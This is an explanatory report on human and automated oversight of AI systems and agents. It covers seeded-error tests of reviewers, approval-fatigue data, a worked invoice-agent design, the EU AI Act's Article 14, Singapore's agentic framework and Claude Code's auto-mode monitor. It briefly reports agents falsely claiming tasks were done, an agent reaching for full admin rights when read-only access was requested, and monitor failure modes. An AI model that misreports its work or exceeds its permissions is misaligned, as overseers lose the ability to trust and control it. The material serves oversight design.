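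A fair test should include officials who decide the same claims without the software. Nobody demanded proof for the old way of working, so demanding it for the reviewers might seem unfair. If officials make more mistakes without the software than with it, a strict rule could also keep a better arrangement out of use. But Green does not propose removing all oversight or rejecting all algorithms, and the agency would have to produce evidence on this same comparison.

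Green's remaining point, and the hardest to answer, is that even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust system acceptable, and a good test result could make it harder to oppose. If a police force uses accurate facial recognition to follow peaceful protesters, reviewers who catch every false match only make the surveillance more effective. Their hit rate doesn't show whether the force should be following protesters at all. This is a good reason to keep public approval separate from the test, even if an agency rejects the rest of Green's proposal.

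It seems right to require an agency to prove that reviewers catch errors before it uses a system for decisions that can seriously harm people, because the agency can produce that proof at moderate cost and the people affected cannot. For a tool that sorts incoming letters, a short trial and a few spot checks may be enough.

### After a failed test

Suppose the agency had decided in advance that the lower end of the interval for the hit rate must be at least 0.70. Its officials caught 80% of the seeded errors, but the interval starts at 0.67, so they have failed. The agency could run a larger test, since one with 200 seeded errors might show that the true rate is high enough. It should not lower the standard after seeing the result. Someone other than the managers who chose the system should also decide whether the arrangement passes, in line with Laux's idea of institutionalised distrust.

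A failed test can have one of three consequences.

**Redesign.** The agency should first find out who missed the errors. If one official missed eight of the ten, that person may need retraining and a new test, as at an airport. If ten officials missed one each, the arrangement is the more likely cause. Gaube and colleagues list conditions for successful monitoring and intervention, which the agency can use to look for the fault:

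| What happened to the missed errors | What to change |
|---|---|
| The evidence was not on the screen | Add the missing record |
| The evidence was there, but officials did not notice it | Display it more clearly, or give officials more time |
| They noticed it but misunderstood it | Provide training or a clearer standard |
| They suspected an error but accepted the output | Change the targets or approval rules that discourage overrides |
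| They rejected the output, but it took effect anyway | Repair the override |

If seven of the ten missed errors involved another person's wages, the agency could show the name and date of birth from each payroll record next to the claim. It could also ask the provider to have the software compare these details with the claim, which would remove the error before it reached an official. Either way, the agency has to repeat the test with new seeded errors, because officials will remember the old ones.

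**Restriction.** The agency can stop using the system for the cases where reviewers fail. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a committee limits an AI tool to certain patient groups. The benefits agency could exclude claims with several payroll records and keep using the software for the rest. It should then recalculate the hit rate for the remaining claims, because the exclusion removes seven of the ten missed errors but may also remove many of the errors that officials caught.

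**Withdrawal.** If neither measure works, or if even a few missed errors would do too much harm, the agency should stop using the system. Elsewhere in the hospital example, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the technical team and reports the problem to the vendor. Stopping is much easier if the agency still has another way to do the work. The ICO's toolkit suggests having a fallback, such as manual processing, and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the system. The benefits agency would need to keep enough officials who can assess claims without the software, and continue to pay families while those officials work through the queue.

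## Overseeing AI agents that take many actions

The reviewers described so far judge one output at a time, such as a fraud flag or a proposed rejection. An AI agent rarely produces just one output. It plans how to reach a goal, then uses tools to search files, run programs, send emails or make payments. It may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at a result.

Agents can also take on long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cited this estimate in February, and newer models can probably handle longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November, reported that the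 abilities of public models were getting harder to measure. The five-hour figure is the time a person would need, so an agent may finish much sooner and leave a reviewer with hours of work to check.

### How small actions add up

Suppose a company uses an agent to process 2,000 supplier invoices a month. For each invoice, the agent takes 12 actions, such as finding the purchase order, comparing it with the delivery record and scheduling the payment. If each action is correct 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the agent gets all 12 right on about 89% of invoices (0.99¹²). It makes at least one mistake on the other 11%, or around 230 invoices a month.

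Actions that are each reasonable can also be harmful together. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it mostly turns away students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader could have approved every refusal without noticing the pattern. Something similar happened in 2025, when Anthropic let a Claude model run an office vending machine. A single discount would hardly have mattered, but *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the agent lost money over the month, partly because it gave steep discounts when employees asked for them.

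After an agent has acted, a reviewer may be unable to work out what it did. The invoice agent's log grows by 24,000 actions a month, and the reviewer can't safely rely on the agent's own summary instead. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* cites a study by Shapira and colleagues, who looked for failures in working agents. Some agents reported they had completed a task when the state of the computer system showed they had not.

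### Approval fatigue

The most obvious safeguard is to have a person approve every action. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to prompt users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. At 15 seconds per prompt, approving all the invoice agent's actions would take 100 hours a month. People who face so many prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

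According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the prompts. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

In its February study, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

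Like override rates, these figures are weak evidence of how closely people were paying attention. Most prompts are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. An interruption doesn't prove that someone caught a mistake, either. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of interruptions, about a third were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. For agents that customers built on Claude, 73% of actions seemed to involve a person in some way, but Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none.

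In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and, once per session, replaced the command shown in an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. Just 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

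The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Some of the decline may also be a selection effect, since people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions. Still, the result fits the earlier research on vigilance.

### Fewer and larger decisions

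People seem to review plans more closely than single actions. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of single actions. Users may often have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, not because it was dangerous, but they probably had to read the plan to form that preference.

Reviewing a plan can also reveal the combined effect of many actions before the agent takes them. Suppose the invoice agent proposes to hold every invoice that lacks an order number. A finance officer who sees this plan may realise that 40 small suppliers would wait weeks for their money. Someone who approved the holds one at a time would be less likely to notice. But approving a plan is useful only if the agent follows it, so the software should make the agent stop and submit a new plan before it does anything the old one did not cover.

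An organisation can prevent some risks without a reviewer by withholding the permissions an agent would need. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control, but an automated check blocked it. If the agent's account had been unable to assign such roles, Anthropic would not have had to rely on the check.

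A person can approve any remaining actions that are hard or impossible to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. At that rate, the invoice agent would take about 190 irreversible actions a month, and a person spending eight minutes on each could review them all in about 26 hours. However, almost half of the actions in the sample came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The invoice agent makes up to 2,000 payments a month, or 8% of its actions, and the company may not get the money back if a payment goes to the wrong account. The company therefore has to consider how much it could lose as well as whether it can reverse the action.

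### Which invoice actions need a person

The company could divide the agent's work like this:

| Action | Does a person decide? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and delivery records | No | Reading changes nothing, and the agent has access only to these files |
| Ask a supplier about a missing order number | No, if the agent uses a standard letter | A mistaken question costs little |
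| Pay an invoice of up to £2,000 that matches its order and delivery record | No, but an officer checks a sample | The possible loss is small |
| Pay a larger invoice, or one that does not match | Yes | The loss could be large, or someone has to settle a disagreement |
| Pay a supplier more than £5,000 in total in a month | Yes | Small payments can add up to a large one |
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | Yes, after calling the supplier on a number the company has verified | One mistake could misdirect every later payment |
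| Delete records or change its own limits | The agent has no permission to do this | The company needs the records to check the agent's work |

A supplier could send five invoices for £1,900 each in one month, £9,500 in total, and every one would be below the £2,000 limit on single payments. With the monthly limit, an officer sees the third invoice, because it brings the total to £5,700.

Suppose officers spend eight minutes on each of the 300 payments a month that need approval, and 15 minutes on each of the 20 suppliers that are new or change their bank details. They also check 5% of the other 1,700 payments, at six minutes each. This takes about 54 hours a month, roughly half the time it would take to click through 24,000 prompts, and officers can look at the evidence for each decision. The company still needs enough staff for busy days.

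The agent should put payments in a queue that the company sends to the bank at 4 p.m., because a stop button alone would not help with payments that have already left the bank. If an alert reaches an officer at 2 p.m., two hours should be enough to open the invoice and remove the payment from the queue.

Inspection afterwards has to begin with independent records, because the agent's report may be wrong about what it paid. The officer should compare sampled invoices with the bank statement. Once a month, someone should also look at the payments together to check, for example, whether small suppliers wait longer to be paid than large ones. If they do, the company can change the agent's instructions before the next month's invoices.

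### Anticipatory oversight

Much of this design work happens before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* develops this idea into a theory. It argues that people who react to an agent's behaviour face a dilemma. If they check every action, they lose the benefit of using an agent, but if they check only overall patterns, they may find the harm too late. They should therefore also exercise oversight in advance, by writing what the paper calls a normative agenda. It has four parts, which for the invoice agent might be:

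- **purposes**, such as paying the right supplier the right amount on time;
- **authorisation boundaries**, such as the payment limits;
- **considerations** for cases the rules do not settle, such as the harm that late payment does to small suppliers;
- **escalation triggers**, such as a new bank account or a sudden rise in held invoices, which bring in a person.

The agent then works within this agenda, and people later inspect its record and revise the agenda. In the correspondence example, the leader might discover from the week's refusals that she had always given students priority but never written this down.

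The paper sets three conditions for the technology. People must be able to express the agenda as reasons that allow exceptions, not just as a fixed list of rules ("articulability"). They must be able to read the agent's record against the agenda ("inspectability"), so a million justifications that nobody has time to read would not be enough. And their revisions must reliably change what the agent does next ("modifiability"). The paper then links these conditions to the abilities that Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires:

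| Part of 14(4) | What anticipatory oversight contributes | What could still go wrong with an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Inspectability | The record is complete, but nobody looks for patterns |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Nothing in the paper's mapping | After months without problems, the officer approves payments unread |
| (c) Interpret the output | Articulability | The agent's stated reason for holding an invoice is not what triggered the hold |
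| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Modifiability, with triggers that hand control to a person | The money has already gone |
| (e) Intervene or stop safely | Modifiability, with the same triggers | A stop halfway through leaves some payments made but not recorded |

The gap at point (b) matters, because people who write agendas and inspect records can become complacent too.

*Regulating AI Agents* is more sceptical about applying Article 14(4) to agents. It argues that the provision assumes people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it. Agents may work faster than anyone can follow, sometimes alongside other agents. An emergency shutdown triggered by a particular event works only if someone foresaw that event. A rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. A company that builds an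 agent on another company's model may also lack the information about that model needed for effective oversight.

This objection is strongest against agents with broad access to the outside world. The invoice company can create some of the conditions that Article 14 assumes. Its payments wait in a queue, so an officer can freeze the queue and reach a safe state in which no more money leaves the company. If a provider can't make a high-risk agent understandable and stoppable enough for effective oversight, it is more natural to conclude that the agent does not comply than that the article is unsuited to agents.

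*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* similarly but more cautiously concludes that organisations should wait to use a high-risk agent if it needs anticipatory oversight and current technology cannot meet the three conditions. The paper leaves open whether using the agent anyway would break Article 14, because the required measures depend on the risk, the agent's autonomy and the context. It also warns that agendas and inspection records can create an "illusion of control" if people produce them only to satisfy a regulator. No experiments yet show that people who write agendas prevent more harm.

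Many agents fall outside Article 14. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that most count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Annex III does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk purpose, so the invoice agent would probably be exempt, while an agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered.

### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's government announced a governance framework specifically for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains.

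The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, describes continuous human oversight of everything agents do as impractical at scale. It recommends that organisations instead define checkpoints that require human approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether the people at those checkpoints are still effective. Such audits go further than the awareness requirement in Article 14(4)(b), but the framework's summary sets no minimum hit rate for them.

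The framework distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

1. The agent proposes, and a person directs and approves every step.
2. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time.
3. The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
4. The agent acts without approval, and people may audit its actions later.

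An organisation can choose different levels for an agent's different tasks. The invoice agent works at the third level for payments and at the fourth for sending standard letters.

IMDA also wants organisations to divide responsibility among their own staff and outside suppliers, because accountability gets spread out when many parties build and run an agent. For the invoice agent, the finance director might be responsible for the payment limits, a technician for the agent's permissions, and the software supplier for reporting changes to the underlying model. IMDA adds that users need to know what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they are responsible for.

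Responsibility is harder to allocate when several agents work together. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads other agents to order too much or too little. If the company's purchasing agent then creates a mistaken order, the supplier's invoice will match it, and the invoice agent will pay. Matching invoices to orders protects the company only if someone has checked the order. IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026 with case studies on topics including multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

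### When software reviews the agent first

Software can also reduce the number of prompts by checking each action and involving a person only in some cases. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic made it the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that checks only some of an agent's actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits within the user's project. An AI model screens the rest quickly, then examines the flagged ones more carefully. The model receives the user's requests and the agent's attempted action, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot sway it with persuasive wording. When the model blocks an action, the agent normally tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns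 to the user.

In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode had allowed. Both caught 137, and both missed 110. Together they would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so under these conditions, having a person also review every action would have added almost nothing.

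Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people may choose different modes for different work and because an AI model graded the harm.

The automated reviewer also makes mistakes. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true share of misses could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user.

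Suppose the invoice company uses similar review software with the same error rates, and 18 of the agent's 24,000 monthly actions are harmful. The software blocks 15 of these, along with 96 harmless actions. A finance officer can easily read all 111 blocked actions, but the other three harmful ones are among the almost 23,900 that the software allowed. If the officer checks 400 of those at random, the chance of finding any of the three is about 5%.

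The officer therefore also has to test the reviewer, the software that decides what reaches them. The company can plant errors, such as a request in a test system to pay an invented supplier, and repeat the test whenever the agent, the reviewer or its rules change. Bank statements and suppliers' complaints can reveal harmful actions that the reviewer allowed. Since the reviewer can mistake a vague request for permission, the officer should also check what it accepted as authorisation. An instruction to "sort out the overdue invoices", for example, does not authorise the agent to pay the ones in dispute.

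Like Bainbridge's plant operators, an officer who rarely hears from the system will also have little idea what the agent has been doing. When control returns to the officer, the screen should therefore show the goal, the actions already taken, and which actions were blocked and why. The company should also keep some decisions with people, however well the automated reviewer performs. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. For the invoice company, the equivalent is a change to a supplier's bank details.
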